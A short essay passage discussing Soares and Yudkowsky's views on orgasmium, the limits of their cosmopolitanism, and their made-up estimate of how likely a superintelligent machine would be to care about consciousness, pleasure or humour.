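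Soares and Yudkowsky don't think consciousness is enough either. In *Losing the Future*, they say that galaxies of orgasmium, in the form of the smallest brains that can feel pleasure, would be a tragedy. They hope instead for "entities who care about one another, having fun". The tiny brains presumably wouldn't mind their condition, so this is a tragedy only by a standard like ours, which includes a dislike of monotony. Their cosmopolitanism is therefore limited, because they respect what other minds enjoy but keep some human requirements for the future as a whole.

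That may be less inconsistent than it looks. They accept that a diverse civilisation might one day choose to include some minds that don't value variety or consciousness, with suitable safeguards, because such minds could add something new. By the same reasoning, we could welcome a single alien who ate the same cheesecake forever and loved every bite. We wouldn't have the same reason to welcome a billion galaxies of identical cheesecake-eaters, even though each would enjoy itself just as much.

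Soares and Yudkowsky put the chance that a superintelligent machine would care about consciousness at well under 50 per cent, a figure they describe as made up, and the chance that it would care about happy consciousness lower still. They think a machine is more likely to end up with something like pleasure than with a sense of humour, because pleasure may be a crude solution to a problem that many minds face, while scientists still argue about why humour evolved. If they are right, other minds might share our pleasure in learning something new but not our sense of humour.
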